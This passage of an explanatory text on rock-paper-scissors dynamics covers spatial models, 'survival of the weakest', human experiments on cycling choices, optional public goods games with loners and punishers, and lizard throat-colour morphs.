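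Much smaller differences between sites were also enough to stop the swings. In one test, most sites always gave way to a winner and the rest did so with probability 0.1. The swings stopped completely even when fewer than 5% of sites were resistant in this way, whether the long-range links were permanent or temporary. When 10% of sites differed from the rest, the swings stopped only when a winner's success probability at those sites was more than 30% lower than elsewhere with temporary links, or more than 60% lower with permanent ones. Site differences also stopped the swings that movement causes.

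The differences matter only if they are tied to particular sites. Giving the three strategies unequal success probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, or drawing a new random probability for every contest, changed almost nothing. Site differences probably matter because a resistant site keeps its old strategy after its surroundings have changed. If rock survives at such a site while paper takes over around it, the rock can start spreading as soon as scissors have replaced the paper, ahead of the next wave of rock. Regions therefore change strategy at different times. Differences that are the same everywhere, or that average out over time, do not have this effect.

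*Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Models with Inhomogeneous Reaction Rates* (2010) compared site-specific rates with uniform ones on ordinary grids. Szolnoki and Perc report that varying the rates between sites had very little effect, as one would expect, because the population as a whole did not oscillate without long-range links.

### Survival of the weakest

So far all three wins have been equally fast. If one strategy starts to win faster, the strategy that beats it benefits. Let $r$ be the rate at which rock converts scissors, $p$ the rate at which paper converts rock, and $s$ the rate at which scissors convert paper. In a well-mixed population, rock's share is constant when its gains from scissors, $r\,x_S$, equal its losses to paper, $p\,x_P$. The same condition for the other two gives

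$$x_R = \frac{s}{r+p+s}, \qquad x_P = \frac{r}{r+p+s}, \qquad x_S = \frac{p}{r+p+s}.$$

Paper's share depends on rock's rate. If all rates are 1 and rock's rate then doubles, paper rises from one third to 50%, while rock and scissors both fall to 25%. Faster rock removes more scissors, which leaves fewer scissors to convert paper, so paper spreads and converts rock. At the new mixture, rock gains 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per follower and loses 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so its higher rate gives it no net growth.

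Slowing a strategy down helps it for the same reason, as in the earlier example in which rock won half as fast as the others and had 40% of the population. If the other two rates are equal, the slowest strategy always ties for the largest share with the strategy it beats. Tainaka (1993), in *Paradoxical effect in a three-candidate voter model*, found a version of this in simulations of voters on a grid, where suppressing one candidate at first could strengthen that candidate later. Marcus Frean and Edward Abraham gave the effect the name "survival of the weakest" in 2001. (It is related to the law of the weakest for finite well-mixed populations, but there the question is which strategy is the last one left.)

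The formula assumes that strategies meet in proportion to their shares. It works well even on a grid, where this assumption is false because contests take place only at the edges of patches. In *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations*, Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2019) lowered one strategy's win probability step by step on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 sites. The shares followed the formula closely, and the weakest strategy was always the most common.

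The agreement breaks down if winners kill and leave empty sites. When killing and reproduction happen at equal rates, except that one strategy kills half as often as the others, the well-mixed equations give that strategy 40% of the sites and the other two 20% each, with 20% left empty. The shares on the grid were clearly different. When the weak strategy killed at between 60% and 100% of the others' rate, the strategy it beats was slightly more common than the weak strategy itself. The well-mixed equations let any individual fill any gap, but gaps on a grid open at the edges of patches, and only adjacent individuals can fill them.

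The rule that the weakest strategy is the most likely survivor can also fail on small grids. Avelino and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each grid size and found that, with moderate movement, the rule held only on grids wider than about 30 sites. With more movement the limit was 110, and if each site had eight neighbours instead of four it was 370. A random start produces large swings in the populations at first, and on a small grid these can eliminate any strategy. Avelino and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study questioned the rule, since that study used grids 50 sites wide and stopped after 250 generations.

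Space makes a bigger difference in a ring of four, where each strategy beats only the next one. In a well-mixed population, any difference between the rates at which they win eliminates two of the four. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that on a square grid all four coexist as long as the one unequal rate is between about 0.86 and 1.18 times the others. In a ring of 14 or more strategies on a square grid, most neighbours are pairs in which neither beats the other, and the pattern eventually stops moving because no patch borders one that it beats.

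### When several neighbours count

In all these models, a contest depends only on the two individuals involved. In *From pairwise to group interactions in games of cyclic dominance* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Perc, 2014), who takes over a site depends instead on each individual's total payoff from all its neighbours, so a third strategy nearby can let the usual loser win.

In one example, rock wins 0.25 from scissors, paper wins 0.98 from rock, scissors win 1 from paper, and the loser loses the same amount. Suppose a rock-player and a scissors-player stand side by side, and each also has one paper neighbour. Rock earns 0.25 − 0.98 = −0.73, and scissors earn −0.25 + 1 = 0.75. Scissors therefore take over the rock site, although rock beats scissors when the two are alone. In simulations with blocks of paper placed along the border between rock and scissors, scissors advanced into rock. In such cases,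 knowing which strategy wins each pairing is not enough to predict which patch will advance.

In *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), payoffs from several neighbours also decide the outcome. A cooperator gives up 0.1 so that its partner gains 1, and a defector gives nothing. A tit-for-tat player gives nothing to defectors and different amounts to cooperators and other tit-for-tat players. In the example that follows, those amounts are 1.5 and 0.1 times the normal donation, respectively, and the tit-for-tat player's own loss scales in proportion.

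| | meets cooperator | meets defector | meets tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Defector earns | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat earns | 0.85 | 0 | 0.09 |

Defectors beat cooperators, cooperators beat tit for tat, and tit for tat beats defectors. However, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors only ties with them, since both earn 0, so its gain rate is zero. By the product test, the swings in a well-mixed population therefore grow towards the boundary cycle. Wang and colleagues also find no stable mixture in such a population.

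On a grid of 600 × 600 sites, tit for tat took over the whole population. Individuals compared their average payoff from four neighbours with that of a random neighbour, and usually copied whoever earned more. Cooperators earn much more than tit-for-tat players, so they quickly replaced tit for tat wherever the two met. Without tit for tat to hold them back, defectors then replaced the cooperators. A few clusters of tit for tat survived where their only neighbours were defectors. These clusters spread slowly, because a tit-for-tat player at the edge earns at most 0.07 more than the defector next to it, and the defector copies it at most 66% of the time. By the time the clusters reached the areas where cooperators had been, the cooperators had disappeared.

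When tit-for-tat players gave one another the full donation, they spread faster and met the cooperators before these died out, and all three strategies coexisted. Tit for tat therefore took over the population only when it was weak. Such a takeover can't happen in a well-mixed population, where every tit-for-tat player keeps meeting cooperators until none are left, so slow growth gives no protection. On a grid, it presumably also requires enough space for at least one isolated cluster to survive the early phase. The population gains little from the takeover, since tit-for-tat players earn 0.09 from one another, while cooperators would earn 0.9.

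## Do people's choices go round in experiments?

When groups of people play rock-paper-scissors for money, their average choices usually rotate in the predicted order. The rotation is easy to see when people can change their choices at any moment, and weak when everyone chooses at the same time.

An experiment can test separately whether people respond to a common strategy by switching to the one that beats it, whether the group's average choices go round in order, and whether they keep going round instead of settling. People could make every switch in the right direction and still settle at a fixed mixture of strategies, and a small group's choices could go round for hours only because chance keeps disturbing them.

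Strategies in these experiments spread because people switch to them, so a strategy's share is the fraction of the group choosing it at a given moment.

### Eight players and a heat map

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) compared two games with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the payoff in the stable game, and the second is the payoff in the unstable game.

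| | meets rock | meets paper | meets scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 36 / 60 | 24 / 0 | 66 / 66 |
| Paper earns | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| Scissors earn | 24 / 0 | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 |

After subtracting what a draw pays, the gains in the stable game are 60, 60 and 30 and the losses are 12, 12 and 6. The unstable game swaps the gains and losses. By the product test, the swings should fade in the stable game and grow in the unstable one. Both games have the same coexistence point, at 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, where everyone earns 48. Classical game theory deals only with this equilibrium, so it predicts the same behaviour in both games. A third game used the unstable payoffs but reversed the loop. The players saw only the labels A, B and C, so habits from the children's game could not guide them.

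Students played in groups of eight, and each earned payoffs against the group's average choice. The screen showed a triangle coloured by how much each choice would currently earn. Players clicked on a corner to choose one strategy, or inside the triangle to choose a mixture. They played each game for five periods of three minutes. In the "instant" version, a click took effect immediately. In the "slow" version, a player's mixture moved towards the clicked point at a speed that would take it from corner to corner in ten seconds. Two other versions divided each period into 20 rounds in which everyone chose at the same time, and one of them did not allow mixtures.

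Cason and colleagues counted turns by drawing a line from the coexistence point to the edge of the triangle and recording how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. They also measured the mean squared distance from the coexistence point. The last column below converts it into the typical distance of one share from its equilibrium value.

| Version | Game | Crossings per period in the loop's direction | Crossings against it | Typical distance |
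|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | stable | 9.3 | 0.9 | 7 points |
| Slow | unstable | 8.3 | 0.0 | 12 points |
| Slow | unstable, reversed | 8.5 | 0.3 | 13 points |
| Instant | stable | 24.1 | 5.8 | 11 points |
| Instant | unstable | 30.3 | 1.9 | 19 points |
| Rounds, mixtures allowed | stable | 2.1 | 1.3 | 13 points |
| Rounds, mixtures allowed | unstable | 1.8 | 0.3 | 17 points |
| Rounds, single strategies | stable | 0.5 | 0.7 | 18 points |
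| Rounds, single strategies | unstable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 21 points |

In continuous play the groups clearly rotated, and they rotated the other way when the payoff cycle was reversed, which is strong evidence that the payoffs caused the rotation. The swings were always wider in the unstable game, as theory predicts. But they stayed smaller than on the Shapley triangle, the limit cycle of best-response dynamics, where the typical distance would be 25 points. The replicator equation predicts that play would approach the boundary, and it did not. Cason and colleagues conclude that noisy best response describes the players better than either best-response dynamics or the replicator equation.

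Surprisingly, the swings persisted in the stable game, where they should have died out. In continuous play, they shrank between the first and last period in nearly every group, but then levelled off. Chance may have kept them going, as it does in McKane and Newman's predator-prey model, since one person in a group of eight can move the average by up to 12.5 points.

Another explanation, suggested by Cason and colleagues, is that players overshoot when many revise at once. In their calculations for the stable game, at one assumed noise level, the population settles only if each step covers less than about 30% of the distance to the noisy best response. Overshooting fits the wider swings seen when people played in rounds, but it seems less likely in the slow version, where the group's average could change only gradually. Testing larger groups could distinguish the two explanations, because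 swings sustained by chance shrink as a group grows.

We can learn little about the stable game from the distances in rounds where people chose single strategies. If eight people chose independently with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, their shares would typically be 16 points from those values by chance, and the measured distance was 18.

Long-run averages are another possible sign of cycling. In the unstable game, they are 24% rock, 31% paper and 45% scissors on the Shapley triangle, compared with 25%, 25% and 50% at the equilibrium. The observed averages in the instant version were 25%, 32% and 44%, very close to the triangle's. But the match may have another cause, because the stable game, which has no Shapley triangle, gave 25%, 32% and 43% in rounds with single strategies. Payoffs are better evidence. Players earned more in the unstable game than in the stable one in all four versions,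 as the triangle implies, whereas the equilibrium payoff is 48 in both games.

### Is there rotation when everyone chooses at once?

Cason and colleagues found no clear rotation in the stable game when people played in rounds. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) disagreed in *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*. They corrected two errors in how the original program counted crossings, but the rotation around the coexistence point was still not statistically significant. When they moved the centre of the count close to the players' actual average mixture, all six groups that played with single strategies showed a net rotation in the loop's direction, of between 1 and 8 turns over five periods.

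Wang and colleagues searched the whole triangle for a suitable centre to count turns around after seeing the data. Counting turns around the mixture that a group actually circles makes sense, but choosing the centre this way makes it easier to find significant results by chance. The rotation they found was also slight, with 4.1 crossings per period in one direction and 3.3 in the other.

More rounds make a weak rotation easier to detect. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students into 60 groups of six that each played 300 rounds. Players met in random pairs each round and afterwards saw only their opponent's choice and the payoff. A draw paid 1, a defeat 0, and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. For each group, they added up the angles by which its mix of choices turned around the point of equal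 thirds in each round. They left out one group whose players rarely changed their choice.

| Payoff for a win | Average net turns in 300 rounds | Groups with net rotation in the loop's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9 | 11 of 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 of 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 of 12 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 of 12 |
| 100 | 5 | 8 of 12 |

Of the 59 groups, 48 rotated in the predicted direction. For all five payoffs, the average rotation was slightly faster in the second half of the session than in the first, so it did not appear to be dying out. Its speed is similar to that implied by the disputed count, in which a group in Cason and colleagues' stable game made about 4 net turns in 95 steps, or one turn in 23 steps. The groups of six needed about 32 to 56 rounds per turn. Both sets of data are consistent with a weak rotation that is barely detectable in six groups playing 100 rounds.

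The payoffs had no statistically significant effect on the speed of rotation. This does not fit the replicator equation, in which small swings near equal thirds cycle at a speed proportional to the gain rate plus the loss rate. Raising the payoff for a win from 1.1 to 100 points should have made the rotation about 90 times as fast. The swings should also have faded when a win was worth more than 2 points.

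### Win-stay, lose-shift

The players in these groups chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, as the equilibrium requires. Zhou notes that when players changed their choice, they were about equally likely to go one step forward in the loop or one step back. A group can still rotate because players changed more often after some results than others. They were most likely to repeat a choice after winning, less likely after a draw and least likely after losing.

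Suppose a very large group has 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. Players repeat a winning choice 50% of the time, a drawn one 40% and a losing one 30%, and otherwise switch to one of the other two at random. Paper players win most often, so they are the most likely to repeat their choice, and scissors players lose most often, so they are the most likely to switch. In the next round the shares are about 34% rock, 33.5% paper and 32.5% scissors. Rock's lead has shrunk and paper is now ahead of scissors, so the group has moved from rock towards paper even though no individual prefers that direction.

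Wang and colleagues tested a rule of this kind using the probabilities, measured in their experiment, that players would move forward or back in the loop after a win, a draw or a defeat. It gave between 5 and 10 turns in 300 rounds for the five payoffs, close to the observed numbers. A rule in which players react only to their own last choice, not to its result, gave almost no rotation. Because the probabilities come from the same players, the agreement shows that such reactions are enough to cause the rotation, but not why people react this way. When a win paid 2 or more, for example, losers most often switched to the choice that would have beaten their opponent's last one.

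In the large group above, most of the excess of rock vanished in a single round, so such a group would settle almost at once even though its members behaved as described. Groups of six can keep cycling because random choices create a new imbalance every round, and the players' reactions then turn it in the same direction. If the real probabilities have a similar effect, the steady rotation over 300 rounds is evidence of cycling in small groups but not in large populations.

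### How far from equal thirds?

Payoffs may affect how far a group strays from equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, even if they do not affect how fast it cycles. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015) had groups of twelve play 100 rounds, with each player facing all eleven others. A draw paid 1, a loss 0 and a win 1.1, 2 or 4. They measured distance from equal shares as the number of players who would have to change their choice to produce four of each, so a group with 8 rock, 3 paper and 1 scissors has a distance of 4.

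If all twelve chose at random, the distance would average 1.9, and 95% of sessions would average between 1.7 and 2.1. When a win paid 1.1, nine of the ten sessions were above this range. When it paid 2 or 4, 19 of the 20 sessions were inside it and one was below. The difference was just as clear in the last 50 rounds, so the groups with small wins were not simply slow to settle.

This agrees with the product test, since a win of 1.1 gives a gain rate of 0.1 against a loss rate of 1. Theory also predicts smaller swings for a win of 4 than for a win of 2, but the observed swings looked alike. Random choices alone move a group of twelve so much that a difference would be hard to see.

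A group could stay far from equal thirds without cycling, for example by playing too much rock in every round, so Hoffman and colleagues also compared successive rounds. In the half of the sessions where players learned their own payoff and the group's average, rounds with many scissors-players tended to precede rounds with many rock-players, as rock did paper and paper did scissors. These players were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice that had earned more than the average than one that had earned less.

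In the other sessions, players learned how many people had made each choice but not the average payoff. Their ways of reasoning seemed to rotate instead. Groups moved from choosing whatever beat the most common choice, to choosing whatever beat that response, to copying the most common choice. The pattern was significant when a win paid 2 or 4 but not when it paid 1.1, the case where theory predicts the strongest cycling.

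### Sharing a pot, with the option to stay out

Loops also arise in games not designed as rock-paper-scissors. One is the optional public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot, free-ride on it or stay out for a small fixed income. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and everyone who joins gets an equal share. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, call those who stay out "loners".

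In one of their examples, five people at a time are invited to play, a contribution costs 1, the pot triples, and loners earn 1.

- Among contributors, everyone joins and groups have five members. A contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the person who makes it, so free riders earn 0.4 more on average.
- Among free riders, the pot is empty. They earn nothing, and a loner earns 1.
- Among loners, a contributor who meets other contributors earns 3 − 1 = 2, which is more than the loner's 1.

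When all three strategies are present, free riders earn more than contributors in every group, yet contributors can do better on average. Hauert and colleagues give the example of two groups of ten in which the pot grows fivefold. One group has eight contributors, who earn 3 each, and two free riders, who earn 4. The other has two contributors, who earn 0, and eight free riders, who earn 1. Overall, the contributors average 2.4 and the free riders 1.6, because most contributors are in the good group. (Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.)

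Loners make this possible by keeping groups small. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor, so contributing is profitable. With the numbers above, contributors earn more on average than free riders once loners exceed about 46% of the population. Loners then rejoin the game because contributors are doing well, the groups grow, and free riders earn more again.

### Why the loop closes and where it is slow

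The payoff formulas also show why the swings neither grow nor shrink under the replicator equation. Let $z$ be the share of loners and $f$ the fraction of contributors among those who join. With groups of $N$ invited players, a multiplier $r$ and a loner's income $\sigma$, the equation becomes

$$\dot z = z(1-z)(1-z^{N-1})\,\big[\sigma-(r-1)f\big], \qquad \dot f = f(1-f)\,G(z),$$

where $G(z)$ is the contributors' average payoff minus the free riders', which depends only on $z$. Whether loners increase depends only on $f$, and whether contributors gain on free riders depends only on $z$. In the example, loners increase when fewer than half of those who join contribute, and $f$ rises when loners are above 46%. Neither quantity has a tendency to return to its own middle value, so nothing damps the swings and nothing amplifies them.

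Dividing one equation by the other separates the terms in $f$ from those in $z$. Integrating both sides then gives a quantity that stays constant along every path, much as the product of the shares does in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Topaz describes such dynamics as Hamiltonian, a term from the mechanics of systems without friction. When $r$ is above 2, every population that contains all three strategies therefore follows a closed orbit, unless it starts at the coexistence point. When $r$ is 2 or less, there is no coexistence point, and brief bursts of contribution interrupt long periods in which almost everyone stays out.

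The slow step is the loop's tied win, in which contributors replace loners, because a contributor without partners earns only the loner's income. A free rider among loners earns the same, so neither gains or loses much while loners dominate. The table gives the time each winner needs under the replicator equation to reach half of a population that contains only it and the strategy it beats.

| Match | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
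|---|---|---|
| Loners replace free riders | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Free riders replace contributors | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Contributors replace loners | 28 | 254 |

Other rules for switching strategies give different results. Hauert and colleagues found stable oscillations in simulations in which players always copied a randomly chosen player who was doing better. When players instead switched to whichever strategy was currently best, the oscillations faded and the population settled into a mix of the three strategies. We therefore cannot predict from the model alone whether people would keep cycling.

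### Twenty groups of students

EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* lists one experimental verification of the model, published by Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski in 2003. They divided 280 biology students into 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six of the 14 to decide anonymously whether to take €1.25 as a loner or join the public goods game. Those who joined could put €1.25 into a pot that grew by a factor of 3.6. All 14 then saw the results on a screen.

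In the first seven rounds, the screen showed the students invented results. Six groups saw mostly loners (79% on average), eight saw mostly contributors (61%) and six saw mostly free riders (64%). In the eighth round, the most common choice was contributing in the groups shown mostly loners, free riding in those shown mostly contributors and staying out in those shown mostly free riders. Because the experimenters set each starting point, this is the most direct evidence that people take every step of the loop.

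Contributing also became the most common choice among supposed loners in the first round that counted, although this step is by far the slowest under the replicator equation. The slowness seems to come from copying, since people who can work out the payoffs do not have to wait for someone successful to copy.

The other 50 rounds used real results. Whenever the most common choice changed from one round to the next, the experimenters noted whether the change followed the loop. It did so significantly more often than not. To make the oscillations visible, they also lined up the groups at the round in which a given strategy first reached its peak, then averaged the following rounds. The other two strategies rose in the predicted order. (The fall of the strategy used for the alignment means little, since any share tends to fall after its highest value.)

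Averaged over all groups, the shares were about 32% loners, 30% contributors and 38% free riders in rounds 21 to 35, and almost the same in the last 15 rounds. Individual groups could still have been cycling, because groups at different stages of the cycle cancel one another out in the average. Loners were less common than the 42% that the model predicts, and 43% of those who joined contributed, compared with a predicted 38%.

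The comparison of changes pools all 50 rounds, so it does not show whether the rotation weakened over time. With only 14 people in a group, chance could have kept the rotation going, as in the smaller groups.

| Experiment | Do people switch to the strategy that beats the common one? | Do average choices rotate? | Does the rotation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues, continuous play | Yes, judging by the direction of rotation | Yes, and the direction reverses with the payoffs | For five periods of three minutes, even in the stable game |
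| Cason and colleagues, play in rounds | Not tested separately | Yes in the unstable game, disputed in the stable one | Too few turns to tell |
| Wang and colleagues, groups of six | Partly: winners stay and losers switch | Yes, in 48 of 59 groups | For 300 rounds, with no slowing |
| Hoffman and colleagues, groups of twelve | Yes, when players saw the average payoff | Indirectly, through links between rounds | Not measured, though distances stayed large when a win paid 1.1 |
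| Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski | Yes, for all three steps | Yes, in the predicted order more often than not | Not measured |

### Adding punishment

Many people will pay to punish free riders, which adds a fourth strategy to the optional game. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, calculated what happens in a finite population of 100 when punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 to fine each free rider in their group 1. Otherwise the game is the example above, with five invited players, a tripled pot and a loner's income of 1. Players copy successful others, and mutations are very rare. The population then spends nearly all its time with everyone following one strategy, in these proportions:

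| Game | Contributors | Free riders | Loners | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, no punishers | 39% | 13% | 48% | – |
| Optional, with punishers | 14% | 5% | 9% | 72% |
| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 100% | – | 0% |

Punishers need the loop in order to spread from small numbers. A single punisher among many free riders spends so much on fining them that it earns little, so punishment cannot spread when everyone has to take part. When players can stay out, free riders give way to loners. Groups are then small and there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers can spread among loners just as contributors do.

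The population still cycles occasionally after that. When there are no free riders left, punishers and ordinary contributors earn the same, so contributors can replace punishers by chance. Free riders then invade, and the cycle repeats until punishers return. If punishers also fine loners, they hold the population only 40% of the time instead of 72%, because these fines make it harder for punishers to become established.

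These results come from a model, and people do not punish only free riders. Topaz cites public goods experiments in sixteen groups of participants in which players often punished contributors. Topaz also describes a model that allows every kind of punishment, in which most players who punish contributors are loners. These loners' fines keep contributors from spreading among them, which blocks the step that restarts cooperation.

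## Do such loops, and the swings they predict, occur in nature?

A few loops occur in nature, but most sets of competitors that biologists have tested form rankings instead. The longest record of strategies rising and falling in the order a loop predicts comes from a small Californian lizard, and weather seems to drive those swings as much as the loop does. Strains of laboratory bacteria beat one another in a loop, but in several experiments the expected cycles or coexistence did not appear.

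For each case, we check whether anyone measured which strategy beats which, whether those results form a loop, and whether the strategies' shares of the population oscillated.

### Three kinds of male lizard

The side-blotched lizard (*Uta stansburiana*) usually lives for one breeding season. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of finding mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males have no territory, look like females, and mate secretly on other males' land. Orange males take females from blue ones. Yellow males get past orange ones, who cannot watch a large territory. Blue males keep yellow ones away.

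Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively recognised the loop in their field data and published the finding in 1996. From 1990 to 1995, they marked every adult lizard on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop, mapped each one's home range, and counted the females that each male had to himself or shared with other males. They calculated how these numbers changed with each additional neighbour of a given colour. Hilbe (2025) reproduces the data in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*.

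| Win | Effect on the winner, per neighbour of the losing colour | Effect on the loser, per neighbour of the winning colour |
|---|---|---|
| Orange over blue | 1.10 more females to himself | 0.11 fewer females to himself |
| Yellow over orange | 0.23 more females to himself, 0.54 more shared | 0.55 fewer shared females |
| Blue over yellow | 0.25 more shared females | No figure per neighbour, but yellow males had fewer females to themselves than the others |

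These measurements show which colour gains from which, and the gains form a loop. They do not provide the six rates that the product test needs, because they come from different years and count females in two different ways. All three colours were also present throughout, so nobody saw one colour replace another in a population with only those two.

The most common colour was blue in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The loop predicts this order, but the record covers only one cycle. If each new leader had been picked at random from the other two colours, all three changes would have followed the loop one time in eight. The neighbour effects are therefore stronger evidence for the loop than the changes in colour frequencies.

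A second species, the European common lizard, seems to play the same game. UC Santa Cruz reported that its orange males rely on force, its yellow males rely on deception, and its white males guard their mates and cooperate against the yellow males.

### A longer record, and the weather

A longer record should show whether the swings attributed to the loop in side-blotched lizards last. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) used counts from the original site for 1990 to 2013. It also used three new populations, which Sinervo's group had founded in 1999 with laboratory-bred lizards. At the start, the most common colour genes were orange in one population (52%), yellow in another (56%) and blue in the third (44%).

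Friedman and colleagues used a version of the replicator equation that moves in yearly steps, and looked for the payoff table that best predicted each year's shares from the previous year's. Payoffs estimated this way reflect everything that affects how many sons reach adulthood, whereas earlier estimates counted only the young a male fathered.

In the new table, yellow does best when orange is common, blue does best when yellow is common, and orange does best when blue is common. But each colour also does worst against itself, and in any pair of colours, a rare male of either colour does better than the common males of the other. Any two colours would therefore coexist, so no colour beats another by the definition used so far. The best colour still rotates, which makes the population circle, but there is no boundary cycle for it to approach.

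With average weather and density, the shares would settle at about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. Even if one colour started at 80% and the others at 10% each, this would take at most five to eight years. Yet the observed shares rose and fell every four to five years for more than two decades. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to population density and summer heat, which they measured as the hours when the air was above the lizards' preferred 37.4 °C. Both change the payoffs from year to year, so the population keeps circling towards a mixture that itself keeps changing. In many years that mixture contained only two colours, which puts the third at risk of disappearing locally.

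The founded populations support this explanation. They began with very different mixtures, but within ten generations their swings were roughly in step with those of the original population. A loop acting separately in each place would not have synchronized their swings, whereas a hot summer affects all four populations at once. These swings resemble quasi-cycles but would not shrink in a larger population, because a hot summer affects a large population as much as a small one.

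### Two alleles instead of three

All of this work assumed that one gene with three alleles, or versions, sets a male's colour, so each colour would be a strategy that fathers pass to sons. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two alleles.

They compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found a difference in a single region, next to a gene called *SPR*. The gene helps to make an orange pigment as well as dopamine, adrenaline and serotonin, so it could affect both colour and behaviour. The region comes in two forms, O and B. All 44 orange males had two copies of O, while 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one B.

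The 20 yellow males had no form of their own. Sixteen carried at least one B, like blue males, and the other four were unusually small, so their yellow may have been temporary. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with a B turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he does not. Earlier fieldwork had found yellow males turning permanently blue late in the season, usually when a territory became vacant.

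If blue and yellow come from the same allele, their shares should rise and fall together. If the three colours come from separate alleles, a rise in one should slightly lower both of the others. In 14 years of field counts, blue and yellow rose and fell together, and both moved strongly against orange. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Sinervo and Lively's estimate that 96% of the variation in throat colour was heritable, since winning a territory is partly luck. The DNA evidence is more direct, though it comes from a small sample of 20 yellow males.

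The new account changes the game, because blue and yellow are no longer strategies that spread separately. What spreads is O or B, and B produces a mixture of two behaviours. A simplified calculation, which ignores the fact that each lizard has two copies of the gene, shows what follows. Let a fixed fraction $q$ of B males be yellow, and let every win gain 2 and every defeat lose 1. A rare B male among orange ones earns on average

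$$2q-(1-q)=3q-1,$$

which is positive if more than a third of B males are yellow. A rare orange male among B males earns $2-3q$, while the B males earn $q(1-q)$ from one another, so orange can enter if $q$ is below about 59%. Between a third and 59%, each allele can spread when rare and both persist. If wins gain 1 and defeats lose 2 instead, there is no value of $q$ at which both can enter, and one allele always takes over. Whether gains exceed losses therefore still matters, but now it decides between coexistence and loss instead of between fading and growing swings.

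Corl and colleagues' fuller models, which use payoffs from field studies, match the first case. Both alleles persisted over a wide range of yellow fractions, but orange took over when too few B males were yellow.

### What this does to the cycles and to the risk of loss

In the three-allele model, one cycle took 44 generations, far longer than the roughly five years that biologists have seen in the field. One version of the two-allele model had cycles of six generations. Its males nearly matched the best ratio of blue to yellow each year, but with a bias towards blue. Some other versions of the two-allele model did not cycle at all.

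With two alleles, the state of the population is a single number, the share of B. It cannot circle a point as three shares can, so under the replicator equation it would settle. Cycles in the two-allele model probably come from overshooting between one yearly generation and the next. If so, they differ in kind from the rotation of three inherited strategies, even though the colours still become common in turn.

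The difference in the risk of losing a type is large. Corl and colleagues simulated populations of various sizes 1,000 times each for 1,000 generations. With 100 lizards, the results were:

| Model | Trials that lost an allele |
|---|---|
| Three alleles | 91% |
| Two alleles, 40% of B males yellow | 3% |
| Two alleles, with the best ratio of blue to yellow each generation | 0% |

The two-allele model was more stable at every population size when 30% to 60% of B males were yellow, probably because a lost colour can return. If there are no yellow males one year, some B males in the next generation will again lack a territory and can become yellow, whereas a lost yellow allele would be gone for good. Plasticity can therefore restore a lost colour in these lizards, roughly as mutation restores a lost strategy in the models.

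The new genetics also casts doubt on the 2017 payoff estimates, which were based on a model that treated each colour as an allele. If blue fathers have some yellow sons, a year with many blue males will be followed by one with more yellow males. In a model with three inherited colours, this would look like blue doing badly against itself, one of the patterns Friedman and colleagues found. The weather may still drive the swings, but its effect needs to be estimated again with two alleles.

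### Populations that lost a colour

Side-blotched lizards live across much of western North America, and not all populations have three colours. In 2010, Ammon Corl, Sinervo and others compared populations across this range and found that the three colours are widespread and millions of years old, but that lineages have lost at least one of them eight times. Friedman and colleagues count the losses by colour, with seven for yellow and two for blue.

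In a strict loop, losing yellow should leave only orange, since orange beats blue. Some northern populations do have only orange males, but others have kept both orange and blue. The 2017 payoffs allow the two to coexist, because each can spread when rare. Their coexistence fits less well with the two-allele model, in which orange takes over when there are few yellow males, unless the payoffs in the north are different.

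Climate may explain which colour disappears, because yellow males father most of their young late in the season and northern summers are short and cool. When Friedman and colleagues put local temperatures into their model, it predicted the frequency of each colour across the range better than chance, though it fit yellow least well.

### Wall lizards

Common wall lizards (*Podarcis muralis*) in Europe also have three throat colours: white, yellow and orange. The colours coexisted for millions of years, but *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Tobias Uller and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new form of the species is ending that. The form is larger, more aggressive, green and black, and always white-throated, and it is spreading from the area around Rome. According to the Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years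 of color diversity to disappear* (2026), data from 220 populations show that yellow and orange throats vanish wherever the new form arrives. The same has happened in neighbouring lineages that acquired the green-and-black look by interbreeding.

The genes for the new body pattern are not physically linked to those for throat colour, so white did not spread just by being inherited along with the pattern. The researchers suspect that the newcomers' aggression changed the competition among males, which removed whatever had favoured the rarer colours.

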